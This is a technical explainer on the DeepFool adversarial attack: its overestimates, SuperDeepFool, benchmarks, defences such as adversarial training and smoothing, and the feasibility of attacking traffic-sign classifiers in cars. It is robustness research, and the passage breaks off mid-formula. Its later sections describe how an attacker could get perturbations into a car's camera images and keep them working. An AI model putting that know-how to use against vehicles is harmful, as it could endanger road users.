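Many of DeepFool's perturbations are not the smallest possible, according to Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, who include Moosavi-Dezfooli, a co-author of the original DeepFool paper. They tested whether the perturbations end on the decision boundary and meet it at a right angle, as the smallest possible perturbation would, and found that many do neither.

The first test shrank the perturbations of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images by various factors. A perturbation that ends exactly on the boundary should stop working as soon as it is shortened. Many of DeepFool's kept working until they had lost about a tenth of their length, so the original perturbations had gone well past the boundary.

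The second test measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at its end point, which is 1 for a minimal perturbation. The cosine was 0.89 for LeNet, a small network, but only 0.14 for the much deeper ResNet-18 and 0.21 for the similarly deep WRN-28-10. A cosine of 0.14 corresponds to an angle of 82 degrees, so the perturbation runs almost parallel to the boundary instead of perpendicular to it.

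SuperDeepFool adds a correction for the direction:

1. Run DeepFool until the label changes, and call the resulting point x̃.
2. At x̃, compute w, the gradient of the new label's score minus the gradient of the original label's score. This vector is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes.
3. Keep only the part of the perturbation that lies along w. The new point is x₀ + ((x̃ − x₀)ᵀw / ‖w‖²) w, where x₀ is the original image.
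4. If the new point has the original label again, return to step 1 and continue from there. Otherwise stop.

Step 3 multiplies the perturbation's length by the cosine of its angle to w, so the perturbation never gets longer. The shortened perturbation often fails to reach the boundary, and the next run of DeepFool starts from a point that lies in a better direction from the original image. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tried projecting after every DeepFool step, or three times in a row, but this produced longer perturbations. They suspect that repeated projections undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary.

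The gains were large. The table gives median L2 norms for pixel values between 0 and 1, with the average number of gradients per image in brackets.

| Network | Data | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.26 (14) | 0.09 (25) |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 0.29 (19) | 0.10 (32) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.31 (23) | 0.09 (37) |
| ResNet-50, trained on adversarial examples | ImageNet | 1.36 (34) | 0.80 (49) |
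| Network trained for provable robustness | MNIST | 5.31 (43) | 1.37 (52) |

DeepFool also failed to change the label of 6.6% of the images on the last network. Five other methods, including Carlini-Wagner, found median perturbations between 0.10 and 0.13 on the CIFAR-10 WRN-28-10, so the evidence against DeepFool does not come only from the new attack. This matters because papers that present a new attack tend to report that it beats the old ones.

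A line search is a repair that takes less computation. It shortens the finished perturbation until it only just changes the label. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that this cut DeepFool's perturbations by 15% to 19% on four CIFAR-10 networks. On the network with standard training, the perturbation size fell from 0.19 to 0.16, while SuperDeepFool with the same line search reached 0.09. Most of the excess on that network therefore came from the perturbation's direction, which a line search cannot correct. On one of the three adversarially trained networks, the line search brought DeepFool to within 9% of SuperDeepFool. The 0.19 does not match the 0.26 in the main comparison, so it is safer to compare figures only within a single test.

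SuperDeepFool is not guaranteed to find the minimum either. The SuperDeepFool paper proves that repeated projections lead either to a perturbation at a right angle to the boundary or to one that shrinks to nothing, but it gives no such proof for the combination of projections and DeepFool steps.

### Putting a bound on the error

Brau and colleagues instead used a less accurate estimate whose error they could bound. For each rival class, their method computes the gradient of the score gap once, at the original image, and follows that fixed direction until the two scores are equal. Finding that point means finding the root of a function of one variable, which bisection can do by repeatedly halving an interval. The estimate, t, is the smallest distance to such a point over all rival classes.

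The true distance d cannot exceed t, because the crossing point is itself on the boundary. Brau and colleagues prove that close to the boundary t also cannot be much too large:

t / c ≤ d ≤ t

Here c is a factor the user picks between √2 and 2. The left inequality holds only for images within a certain radius of the boundary. A smaller c gives tighter limits but may shrink that radius.

For c = 1.461, the proof's guarantee holds within a radius of about 0.135 times the smallest gradient length near the boundary, divided by a bound on how fast the gradient changes. For the ellipse, the gradient's length is at least 4 on the boundary and the bound on its rate of change is 8, so the guaranteed radius is less than 0.07. The start at (3, 1) is far outside this radius, and a line from there along the gradient misses the ellipse. From (2.46, 0.28), where DeepFool's first step ended, the line along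 the gradient hits the ellipse after 0.511, compared with a true distance of 0.500, so the estimate can be good well beyond the guaranteed radius.

Nobody can compute these constants for a typical image classifier, so Brau and colleagues estimated the radius from test images. One of their four networks, a compact classifier for GTSRB signs with an error rate of 1.2%, had an estimated radius of 0.58 for c = 1.461. If the line from a sign reaches the boundary at t = 0.5, the sign must be within that radius, and its true distance from the boundary should lie between 0.34 and 0.5.

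The inequality is a theorem, but applying it to this network relies on an estimated radius, so the lower limit is not guaranteed. For 0.54% of the 745 signs within that radius, or about four signs, another attack found a perturbation shorter than the limit.

In the same experiments, Brau and colleagues tested DeepFool directly on traffic signs. They estimated the true distance for each sign as the length of the shortest perturbation that any of three attacks found: DeepFool, DDN and a slow optimisation method similar to Carlini-Wagner. They averaged the results over 5,485 correctly classified signs, all with an estimated distance below 2.

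| Method | Average distance on GTSRB |
|---|---|
| Shortest of three attacks | 1.204 |
| Slow optimisation | 1.262 |
| DDN | 1.343 |
| DeepFool | 1.516 |
| Root-finding with bisection | 1.667 |

DeepFool's average perturbation was 26% longer than the best known. The true excess is at least this large, because the reference perturbations may also be longer than necessary. The slow optimisation used about 35,000 network evaluations per sign, whereas DeepFool used about three per class.

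On CIFAR-10 the corresponding excess was 22%, which is hard to reconcile with the factor of almost three that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured. The two groups tested different residual networks, and Brau and colleagues left out images far from the boundary. Differences between DeepFool implementations may also have contributed. The 26% figure is more relevant to a small sign classifier, but it comes from a single network.

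### DeepFool in AttackBench

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions, with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each image, they recorded the length of the shortest perturbation that any attack found. They then scored each attack by how close its perturbations came to these lengths.

The score uses a curve of the network's accuracy as the permitted perturbation grows. A is the area under an attack's curve, A* is the area under the curve of the record distances, and ε₀ is the largest record distance. The score is

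(accuracy on unchanged images × ε₀ − A) / (accuracy on unchanged images × ε₀ − A*)

and an attack that matches every record scores 100%.

A low score means that an attack is poor compared with the best, but it does not show by what factor the attack's perturbations are too long. Suppose a network classifies two images correctly and the record distances are 1 and 2. An attack whose perturbations are 20% too long scores 80%. If the record distances are instead 1.8 and 2, the same 20% excess gives a score of zero, because both perturbations are then longer than ε₀.

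Foolbox's DeepFool averaged 40.6% over five CIFAR-10 networks in the L2 norm, one of the five worst results, while the best attack averaged 92.9%. The results varied widely between networks.

| CIFAR-10 network | DeepFool | FGSM | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.2% | 45.5% | 98.9% |
| Certified defence | 57.6% | 45.6% | 88.7% |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 27.1% | 25.6% | 98.0% |
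| Gradient obfuscation | 0.9% | 38.6% | 95.8% |
| Adversarial training with augmented data | 50.0% | 35.9% | 98.4% |

The network with gradient obfuscation has an activation function that makes its gradients unreliable for locating the boundary. DeepFool still changed the label of every image, but nearly always with perturbations far longer than the record. The likely cause is its linear approximation of the boundary, since FAB, a later attack that also uses one, scored about 97% on the undefended network and about 1% on this one. Someone who tested this defence only with DeepFool would conclude that it worked very well.

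FGSM did better here than in 2015. Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest step size at which it succeeded, instead of fixing one that caused 90% of the images to be misclassified. In L-infinity, FGSM averaged 62.9% over the five networks, compared with 46.8% for DeepFool. DeepFool's original lead over FGSM evidently does not hold for every network and set-up.

The comparison slightly disadvantages DeepFool because it stops as soon as the label changes. On the undefended network, it used about 160 of the 2,000 permitted passes, while the leading attacks used at least half. The score also depends on the implementation. DeepFool's original code also scored 67.2% on that network, but the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored 47.9%, used all 2,000 passes and changed the label of only 78% of the images. AttackBench did not include SuperDeepFool.

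### An upper bound

A DeepFool distance is an upper bound on the minimal perturbation. If DeepFool changes an image's label with a perturbation of length 0.26, the minimum is at most 0.26, but DeepFool's output doesn't show how much smaller it is, if at all. DeepFool can therefore prove that a classifier is fragile at an image, by finding a short perturbation, but a long distance doesn't prove that the classifier is robust there.

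The bound holds only if the label changed, so a failed run gives no information about the distance. If the software did not clip pixel values to the permitted range, the smallest perturbation that stays within that range may be longer than the bound. Rounding could erase much of a very short perturbation. On a CIFAR-10 image, a length of 0.09 amounts to a typical change of only 0.4 levels out of 255 per pixel value.

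DeepFool's overestimate varies widely between networks, so it can rank their robustness incorrectly. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. DeepFool's median distance was 0.40 without pooling and 0.90 with it, which suggests that pooling more than doubled the network's robustness. SuperDeepFool's medians were 0.16 and 0.21, a gain of about 30%. Most of the improvement DeepFool measured came from its larger overestimate on the network with pooling.

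Running several attacks on each image and keeping the smallest successful perturbation reduces the overestimate. Every successful attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest possible perturbation, so the lowest bound is always the best estimate available. DeepFool takes little enough compute to include among the attacks, but it is a poor choice on its own.

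## How far does accuracy fall when road-scene classifiers are attacked with DeepFool?

DeepFool stops only once the label has changed, so without limits it reduces almost any classifier's accuracy to nearly zero. An accuracy of 1% after the attack therefore shows little more than that the attack ran correctly. Robust classifiers take longer perturbations to fool than fragile ones, but few researchers have published perturbation lengths for traffic signs. The best available figures come from one small GTSRB network and imply that fairly small perturbations can change the label of more than 40% of signs.

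Accuracy after a DeepFool attack can be above zero, because the attack can turn a wrong prediction into the right one. If the attack changes every prediction, accuracy afterwards is at most the original error rate, which is 1.2% for a network that started at 98.8%.

### Accuracy at a perturbation budget

A more useful figure is the accuracy that remains at a stated perturbation budget. Let d be the length of the perturbation that DeepFool found for an image, with d = 0 if the classifier was wrong from the start. An attacker with budget ε can then fool the classifier on every image whose d is no larger than ε, which leaves

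accuracy(ε) = (number of images with d > ε) / (number of images)

Plotting this against ε gives an accuracy-budget curve. The curve starts at the clean accuracy (the accuracy on unaltered images) and can only fall from there. The table gives an example with ten images and invented distances.

| Image | Distance d | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (already wrong) | wrong | wrong | wrong |
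| 2 | 0.10 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | 0.15 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | 0.20 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | 0.30 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 6 | 0.45 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 7 | 0.60 | right | right | wrong |
| 8 | 0.90 | right | right | wrong |
| 9 | 1.40 | right | right | right |
| 10 | 2.50 | right | right | right |
| Accuracy | 90% with no attack | 60% | 40% | 20% |

A paper could report the accuracy from a single DeepFool run on these images as 60%, 40% or 20%, depending on the perturbation budget it sets, or as 0% if it sets none. All four figures would be correct, but each means little unless the paper also states what budget it used, if any.

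The area under the curve equals the average of the ten distances, 0.66 here. The average distance therefore summarizes the whole curve, including budgets too large for any attacker to use unnoticed. Image 10 alone contributes more than a third of the total distance. For a small budget, only the left end of the curve matters, and the average may not reflect it.

DeepFool's curve also lies too high wherever its perturbations are longer than necessary, so, like the curve from any attack, it is an upper bound on the true one. If every distance in the table were twice the true minimum, the true accuracies at the three budgets would be 40%, 20% and 10% instead of 60%, 40% and 20%.

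Each PGD run measures accuracy at one perturbation budget. PGD and DeepFool are comparable only in the same norm. For pixel values between 0 and 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.03 allows an L2 length of up to 0.03 × √3,072 = 1.66 on a 32 × 32 RGB image, but a DeepFool perturbation of that length may well change some pixel values by far more than 0.03.

It isn't obvious which L2 budget is right for a road sign. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues concede that limiting attackers by L2 length may not seem realistic for images, but defend it as a basic case that can be analyzed. Since there is no agreed budget, a paper should show the curve of accuracy against budget, or at least several points on it.

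### When DeepFool gives up

DeepFool can fail because software limits the number of steps it takes. Most networks need only a few steps, so the limit usually makes no difference. *FUNN*, a 2018 paper on a network trained partly without labels, shows what can happen when the limit does matter.

*FUNN* (2018) reports that the L2 version of DeepFool, limited to 50 steps, succeeded on 0.5% of images. The success rate rose as the step limit increased.

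| Step limit | L2 DeepFool succeeds | L-infinity DeepFool succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.13% |
| 200 | 1.35% | 89.20% |
| 1,000 | 15.25% | not given |

DeepFool barely reduced the classifier's accuracy in 50 steps, even though FGSM, a much cruder attack, fooled the same classifier on close to 100% of images. A test that stopped there could have wrongly suggested that the classifier was robust. DeepFool probably made little progress at each step because its linear approximations kept placing the boundary too near or in the wrong direction.

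When DeepFool fails on an image, the accuracy-budget curve has to count that image as correct at every budget. This raises the curve, and a high failure rate can make it useless. A careful report therefore gives the step limit and success rate alongside the distances. If FGSM succeeds on an image where DeepFool failed, the length of the FGSM perturbation can replace the missing distance.

### Measurements on traffic signs

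There is little direct evidence for road-scene classifiers, and DeepFool is not among the sign attacks that Pavlitska and colleagues surveyed. The most informative measurement is the GTSRB comparison by Brau and colleagues, in which DeepFool's perturbations had an average length of 1.516.

That average leaves out every sign with an estimated distance of 2 or more, so it makes the network look more fragile than an average over all signs would. The number of signs included is more informative. Brau and colleagues found 5,485 correctly classified signs within a distance of 2. If they tested all 12,630 signs in the official GTSRB test set, an attacker limited to changes of up to 2 per image could cut accuracy from 98.8% to about 55%. If they tested fewer, the remaining accuracy would be lower. The same calculation for the 745 signs within a distance of 0.58 gives about 93%.

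This is a reconstruction from counts, and the distances behind it come from several methods, so DeepFool alone would leave somewhat more signs correctly classified. On a 32 × 32 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 2 typically changes every value by 9 levels out of 255, which would be faint but perhaps visible. On a larger input, the same length would mean a smaller change per pixel.

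Recent work on traffic signs mostly uses FGSM and PGD rather than DeepFool. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) used both attacks, at ε = 0.03 and ε = 0.05, on the standard image networks AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, with GTSRB and a second sign data set, ArTS. It reports that PGD did far more damage than FGSM. *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025) ran the same two attacks at several values of ε on LISA, a set of about 6,000 annotated images of American signs in 47 classes.

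In these studies, the PGD results are probably a better guide to DeepFool's effect than the FGSM results, because DeepFool, like PGD, recomputes the gradient at each step. FGSM takes only one step, which may go in a poor direction or have the wrong length, so a classifier can withstand it and still have a decision boundary well within the budget. The PGD results are still only a guide, because the attacks limit the largest change to any pixel value, and converting an L-infinity accuracy into an L2 accuracy requires running the network again.

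In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot and colleagues attacked a GTSRB classifier with images perturbed to fool substitute networks. At ε = 0.3, the images fooled the substitutes at least 98.98% of the time. Between 64% and 69% of them also fooled the target, which left its accuracy at roughly a third. The attackers had no access to the target's gradients, so a white-box attack with the same ε should do at least as well.

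The experiment that used ε = 0.3 first divided the images by their standard deviation, so 0.3 may be a smaller change than it appears next to 0.03. If the standard deviation was 64 levels and the attack worked on the rescaled images, ε = 0.3 means 19 levels out of 255. On a 0–1 scale, it would mean 76 levels. Readers can easily misread ε by a factor of four when sign studies don't state how they scaled the pixel values.

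A test on signs should also include random noise as a control. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) did this for networks that separate pairs of GTSRB classes. For each image, it drew random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the length of the smallest successful attack. The 30 × 30 images have 2,700 pixel values, so typically only about 1/√2,700, or 1/52, of a random perturbation's length points towards the boundary. If the boundary were flat, random noise would have to be about 52 times as long as the minimal perturbation to cross it one time in six. A sign classifier can therefore stay accurate under random noise much larger than the DeepFool perturbations that make it fail.

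The networks used in traffic-sign research limit what these figures can show. According to *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024), attack studies kept reusing the same models and settings, and usually tested even new methods on two networks, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. Both date from the sticker experiments of 2017, and LISA-CNN has only three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. DeepFool overestimates the distance to the decision boundary by an amount that varies widely between architectures, so a distance measured on one of these networks would poorly predict the distance on a newer one.

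DeepFool figures for vehicles and pedestrians are even harder to find. General comparisons of attacks tend to use small standard images. PeerJ's *Review History* describes one that ran FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on five networks, all with MNIST, CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. CIFAR-10 includes cars and trucks among its ten classes, but an average that also covers birds, frogs and ships is weak evidence about a vehicle classifier in a car.

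### Fine-tuning on DeepFool images

An obvious way to defend against these attacks is to train the classifier on the images that fool it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this in the original DeepFool paper. They computed a DeepFool image for each training image, then trained their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs, or passes through the data, on the perturbed images alone. They halved the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network. For comparison, they repeated the extra training with FGSM images and with the original images.

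Fine-tuning on DeepFool images raised average robustness by 50% on MNIST and by about 40% for the Network in Network on CIFAR-10. The second gain is small in absolute terms, since the average perturbation needed to change that network's label rose from 2.3% to roughly 3.2% of the image's norm.

Training on FGSM images could make the networks less robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the perturbations were too large, and tested this by multiplying DeepFool's perturbations by two and three before training. Larger factors produced less robust networks. In their example, an enlarged perturbation makes a handwritten "1" look like a "7", so training on that image with the label "1" teaches the network to classify what looks like a "7" as a "1".

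The errors on unaltered test images followed the same pattern.

| Network | Data | Trained on original images | Fine-tuned on DeepFool images | Fine-tuned on FGSM images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Training on DeepFool images improved accuracy slightly in all four cases, while training on FGSM images reduced it in all four. This experiment replaced the training images with adversarial ones. FGSM's inventors instead added an adversarial term to the training objective and reported that MNIST error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, so FGSM training is not always harmful.

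The 2015 results suggest that training on DeepFool images makes a network more robust without reducing its accuracy, and may even raise accuracy slightly. There are two reasons to doubt that this carries over to a defence. First, DeepFool was used both to produce the training images and to measure the gain in robustness, and a network can become harder for DeepFool in particular to fool without its decision boundary moving much further from the images. Second, the networks trained on the same perturbed images in all five epochs. Those images fooled the original network, but they were not updated as training changed the network's weak points.

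### Attacking the retrained network again

In *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Thakur, Ding and Li (2020) retrained two networks with DeepFool images and then attacked them again. The networks were VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and a residual network on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64 × 64 images. Each retraining set contained equal numbers of original and DeepFool images.

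| | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy before retraining | 92.37% | 72.42% |
| Labels changed by DeepFool before retraining | 99% | 99% |
| Clean accuracy after retraining | 92.02% | 72.42% |
| Accuracy on the earlier DeepFool images | 90.13% | 71% |
| Labels changed by a new DeepFool attack | 99% | 99% |

The retrained networks classified the earlier DeepFool images almost as well as unaltered ones, but a new attack succeeded as often as before. Thakur and colleagues conclude that retraining did not defend against DeepFool, and they attribute this to the attack's access to the new network's gradients.

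The conclusion may be right, but the 99% does not establish it. Suppose that retraining made every distance in the ten-image table 40% longer. Accuracy would rise from 60% to 70% at a budget of 0.25, from 40% to 50% at 0.5 and from 20% to 30% at 1.0. DeepFool without a budget would still change every label, so its success rate would not change. The same would be true if the improvement were ten times as large, as long as the algorithm could reach the boundary. Testing the conclusion requires comparing the perturbation lengths before and after retraining.

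The high accuracy on the earlier images is also weak evidence. When DeepFool has converged to the boundary, it multiplies the perturbation by 1.02, which moves the image only slightly across. An image that started at a distance of 1 ends 0.02 beyond the old boundary, so moving the boundary near that image by just over 0.02 can restore the correct label. Retraining may have moved it by little more than that.

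The same study also tested Generative Adversarial Perturbations (GAP), for which the success rate is informative. GAP uses a neural network to produce one fixed pattern for all images, and Thakur and colleagues limited the pattern's L-infinity norm to 10. On CIFAR-10, GAP changed 82% of labels before retraining, 26% after retraining with 9,000 GAP images, and 13% after retraining with 50,000. Because the pattern has a maximum size, retraining can defeat it by moving the decision boundary farther from the images. The difference from DeepFool's 99% is therefore partly due to DeepFool having no size limit.

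### Adversarial training

Adversarial training in its current form repairs the main weakness of the 2015 experiment by computing new adversarial examples as the network changes. Yan and Yin define it as a minimisation with a maximisation inside:

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here θ is the network's parameters, L is the loss and y is the correct label of x. For each training image x, an attack such as PGD searches within the perturbation budget for the image x′ with the highest loss. The training step then adjusts θ to lower the loss at x′, and the next search uses the adjusted network.

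The benefit of adversarial training depends on how well the training method searches for adversarial examples. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) used DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner to measure MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks after four kinds of training. Networks trained normally or with FGSM examples could be fooled by small perturbations on average. Those trained with PGD examples, or with the paper's own modified single-step method, required relatively large ones. This agrees with the poor results from FGSM images in 2015, although the procedures differ. A network can learn to resist one particular gradient step while its decision boundary stays close to the images.

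Adversarial training in this line of work rarely uses DeepFool examples, but DeepFool is still a common test. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) lists it with FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner among the attacks that its adversarial training is meant to withstand. In *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023), where several linked networks learn together, DeepFool never did more damage than the study's worst-case attack on the same model. The paper concludes that robustness to the worst case guarantees robustness to DeepFool. This is true by definition if the worst case is exact, because no attack can succeed within a budget where no successful perturbation exists. But a computed attack only approximates the worst case, so the guarantee is weaker in practice.

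Tests with newer attacks confirm that adversarial training can move the decision boundary much farther from the images. In the ImageNet tests by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, the median distance to the boundary was 4.4 times as large for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 as for the ordinary one when measured with DeepFool, and 8.9 times as large when measured with SuperDeepFool. DeepFool overstated both distances, but it overstated the ordinary network's by a larger factor and so understated the benefit of the training.

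The median distance is the budget at which half the tested images have changed label, so it gives one point on an accuracy-budget curve. The adversarially trained network had a median of 1.36 under DeepFool and 0.80 under SuperDeepFool. At a budget of 1.0, it therefore keeps more than half its labels under DeepFool but fewer than half under SuperDeepFool, so whether it meets a requirement to keep half depends on which attack is used. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also report that training on SuperDeepFool's examples improves on earlier robustness to minimal L2 perturbations, which suggests that DeepFool's basic idea is still useful in training.

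A large DeepFool distance after a new kind of training can also result from misleading gradients, as it did for the gradient-obfuscating network in AttackBench. It therefore needs to be confirmed with attacks that rely less on a linear approximation.

The improvement in accuracy from 2015 does not hold for larger budgets, and adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. To see why, suppose that cropped images of "speed limit 30" and "speed limit 80" signs differ only in 40 pixels of the first digit, by 0.8 in each of the three colour values. The distance between the images is 0.8 × √120, or about 8.8. The midpoint between them can have only one label, so any classifier that labels both images correctly must have a boundary within about 4.4 of at least one of them. A training budget of 1 is well below that limit.

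At dusk or at a distance, the contrast may be only 0.1. The two images are then only 1.1 apart, so their midpoint is 0.55 from each. A training budget of 1 would require the network to give that midpoint both labels, which is impossible. As a result, the network may misclassify some dim signs that it used to classify correctly. Real networks also lose accuracy well before this geometric limit, because they have to stop using faint cues that help on ordinary images but that a small perturbation can reverse.

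It is uncertain how much accuracy on clean images a current sign classifier would lose through adversarial training. In the 2015 table, the Network in Network's error almost doubled after careless fine-tuning on FGSM examples, but that result is not an estimate for a modern procedure. A team that applies adversarial training to signs would need to measure the loss on its own data, preferably with separate figures for dark, distant and blurred signs. Whether the added robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks occur compared with ordinary difficult images.

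### A lower bound on accuracy

Every attack gives an accuracy curve that is either exact or too high. Randomised smoothing can give a lower bound, so that the true accuracy lies between the two curves. Yan and Yin describe randomised smoothing and adversarial training as two promising directions for defence.

The method adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent label. If the base network gives the top class with probability p_A and the next class with probability p_B, the label of the smoothed classifier cannot change within an L2 distance of

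R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, with σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it rises to 0.58. In practice, the software estimates them from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty.

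An image with a correct label and R = 0.32 counts as correct at every budget below 0.32 under any attack. If DeepFool then finds a perturbation of length 0.9 for the same smoothed classifier, the shortest perturbation that changes the label has a length between 0.32 and 0.9. The formula cannot give a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same probabilities would change its label. A particular network may still withstand some perturbations longer than R.

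Smoothing lowers accuracy and adds computing time. On a 32 × 32 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical L2 length of 0.25 × √3,072, or about 14. The base network must recognise signs through noise more than 40 times as long as the certified radius of 0.32, which is hard when a sign is small or dim. The vehicle's computer would also have to classify many noisy copies of each sign while the car is moving.

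## Can a DeepFool perturbation endanger a car on the road?

A DeepFool perturbation is unlikely to endanger a car unless the attacker has access to the car's image data. DeepFool alters a single image, usually through changes too faint and finely spread to reproduce on a printed sign. Researchers have fooled sign classifiers on the street, but they used large, visible stickers designed with other algorithms. Even a successful attack on perception need not cause an accident. In one simulation study, an attack cut a detector's precision almost to zero but barely changed the share of safe drives. A different attack lowered another detector's precision by only a few points but cut the share of safe drives by more than 40%.

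### Access to the image or to the sign

To use DeepFool against a moving car, an attacker has to get the perturbation to the classifier, either through the car's software or through the camera lens. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021) assume the software route for their pixel-level attack, in which someone taps into the driving system and alters the camera images. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) assume an attacker who has no control over the car's systems but can alter objects on the street.

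Whether a DeepFool perturbation reaches the classifier intact depends on where a digital attacker can alter the image. A perturbation added just before the classifier arrives intact, because the software has already cropped and resized the image and usually stores its pixel values as decimal numbers. On the link from the camera, the attacker normally has to round the altered pixel values to whole grey levels, and the software crops and resizes the image afterward.

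The attacker also has to update the perturbation as the video changes. DeepFool fits its perturbation to one image, and in the next frame the sign is slightly larger and in a different place. CAP-Attack, one of the methods that Chen and colleagues tested on openpilot, carries its perturbation over from frame to frame and adjusts it to the movement and size of the vehicle ahead. When that vehicle was within 20 metres, the attack caused an average error of 29.62 metres in the estimated distance. CAP-Attack changes a distance estimate rather than a label, but a similar method could probably keep a DeepFool perturbation up to date against a small sign classifier.

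An attacker with this much access hardly needs a minimal perturbation, though. They could paste a picture of a speed limit sign over the stop sign, or replay an old frame. The main advantage of a minimal perturbation is that people who review the recordings may not notice it.

### Rounding to whole grey levels

In the original DeepFool tests, the smallest average perturbation was 0.19% of the length of the image vector, for GoogLeNet on ImageNet. For an image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical change to a pixel is 0.0019 × 0.45 = 0.00086, or about 0.2 of one grey level out of 255. Most image formats store only whole levels, so if the original image had whole levels too, rounding removes every change smaller than half a level.

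How much of the attack survives rounding depends on how the changes vary between pixels. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.22 levels, only about 2% of them exceed half a level. Rounding turns each of these into a change of one level and removes the rest. The remaining changes are to the pixel values with the steepest slopes, so they still produce about a quarter of the original shift in the score gap, if the scores are roughly linear. DeepFool aims only 2% past the boundary, so this is far too little to cross it, and the classifier gives the original label again.

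Rounding defeats the minimal perturbation, but an attacker can easily compensate by doubling every change before rounding. About a quarter of the pixel values then move by one level, and the score gap shifts by about 1.9 times the amount needed. The typical change is half a level, which nobody would see.

Rounding matters even less for a small sign classifier. Brau and colleagues measured an average DeepFool perturbation length of 1.516 on GTSRB, or about 7 levels per pixel value on a 32 × 32 image.

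Camera noise affects a classifier less than a DeepFool perturbation of the same size, because the noise has a random direction. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) generated 16,500 random perturbations with the same magnitudes as DeepFool's and added them to the same images. For AlexNet, the mean of κ, the paper's sensitivity measure, was about 101 with DeepFool's perturbations and less than 2 with the random ones. By the same logic, noise rarely pushes an image back across the decision boundary if the attacker has moved it well past. But DeepFool normally leaves an image only just across the boundary, where noise can easily push it back.

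### Resizing, compression, distance and angle

Resizing weakens the perturbation. Shrinking an image from 224 × 224 to 32 × 32 pixels averages each block of 49 pixels into one. If the changes within a block have unrelated signs, they mostly cancel out, and the typical change shrinks to a seventh. JPEG compression also weakens faint, fine patterns, because it rounds the strength of each pattern within a small block of pixels and rounds fine patterns most coarsely.

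Chen and colleagues used this kind of processing as a defence. They did not test it against DeepFool, but their results for FGSM and Auto-PGD give some idea of which steps matter. Within 20 metres, median blurring, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, reduced Auto-PGD's average distance error from 34.45 to 25.57 metres. Randomisation, such as random resizing and padding, reduced it to 5.04 metres. Storing fewer grey levels did not reduce FGSM's error at that range, which went from 18.34 to 19.47 metres. Randomisation also caused errors itself. With it, the average error between 60 and 80 metres was about −24 metres even when the attack was only random noise.

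A sign on the street goes through all of this, and its size in the image also keeps changing. A stop sign 76 centimetres high, seen through a camera with an assumed focal length of 1,000 pixels, is about 10 pixels high at a distance of 76 metres and 63 pixels high at 12 metres. The far image contains 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 values. The software enlarges it to the 3,072 values the classifier expects, but can't recover detail the camera never recorded. Viewed 60 degrees from head-on, the sign also appears half as wide.

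Eykholt and colleagues point out other obstacles. A camera may not register very faint changes, and a printer doesn't reproduce every colour exactly. Digital attacks also change the background around the sign, which an attacker on the street cannot control and which looks different from every position. DeepFool does not account for these obstacles.

### The dispute of 2017

In 2017, Lu, Sibai, Fabry and Forsyth published a paper with the title *No Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*. Eykholt and colleagues cite it for the point that physical conditions can destroy perturbations from digital-only algorithms. They accepted that point and designed an attack, Robust Physical Perturbations, to withstand those conditions. It looks for the perturbation r that minimises

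λ‖M · r‖ + N + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · r)), y*)

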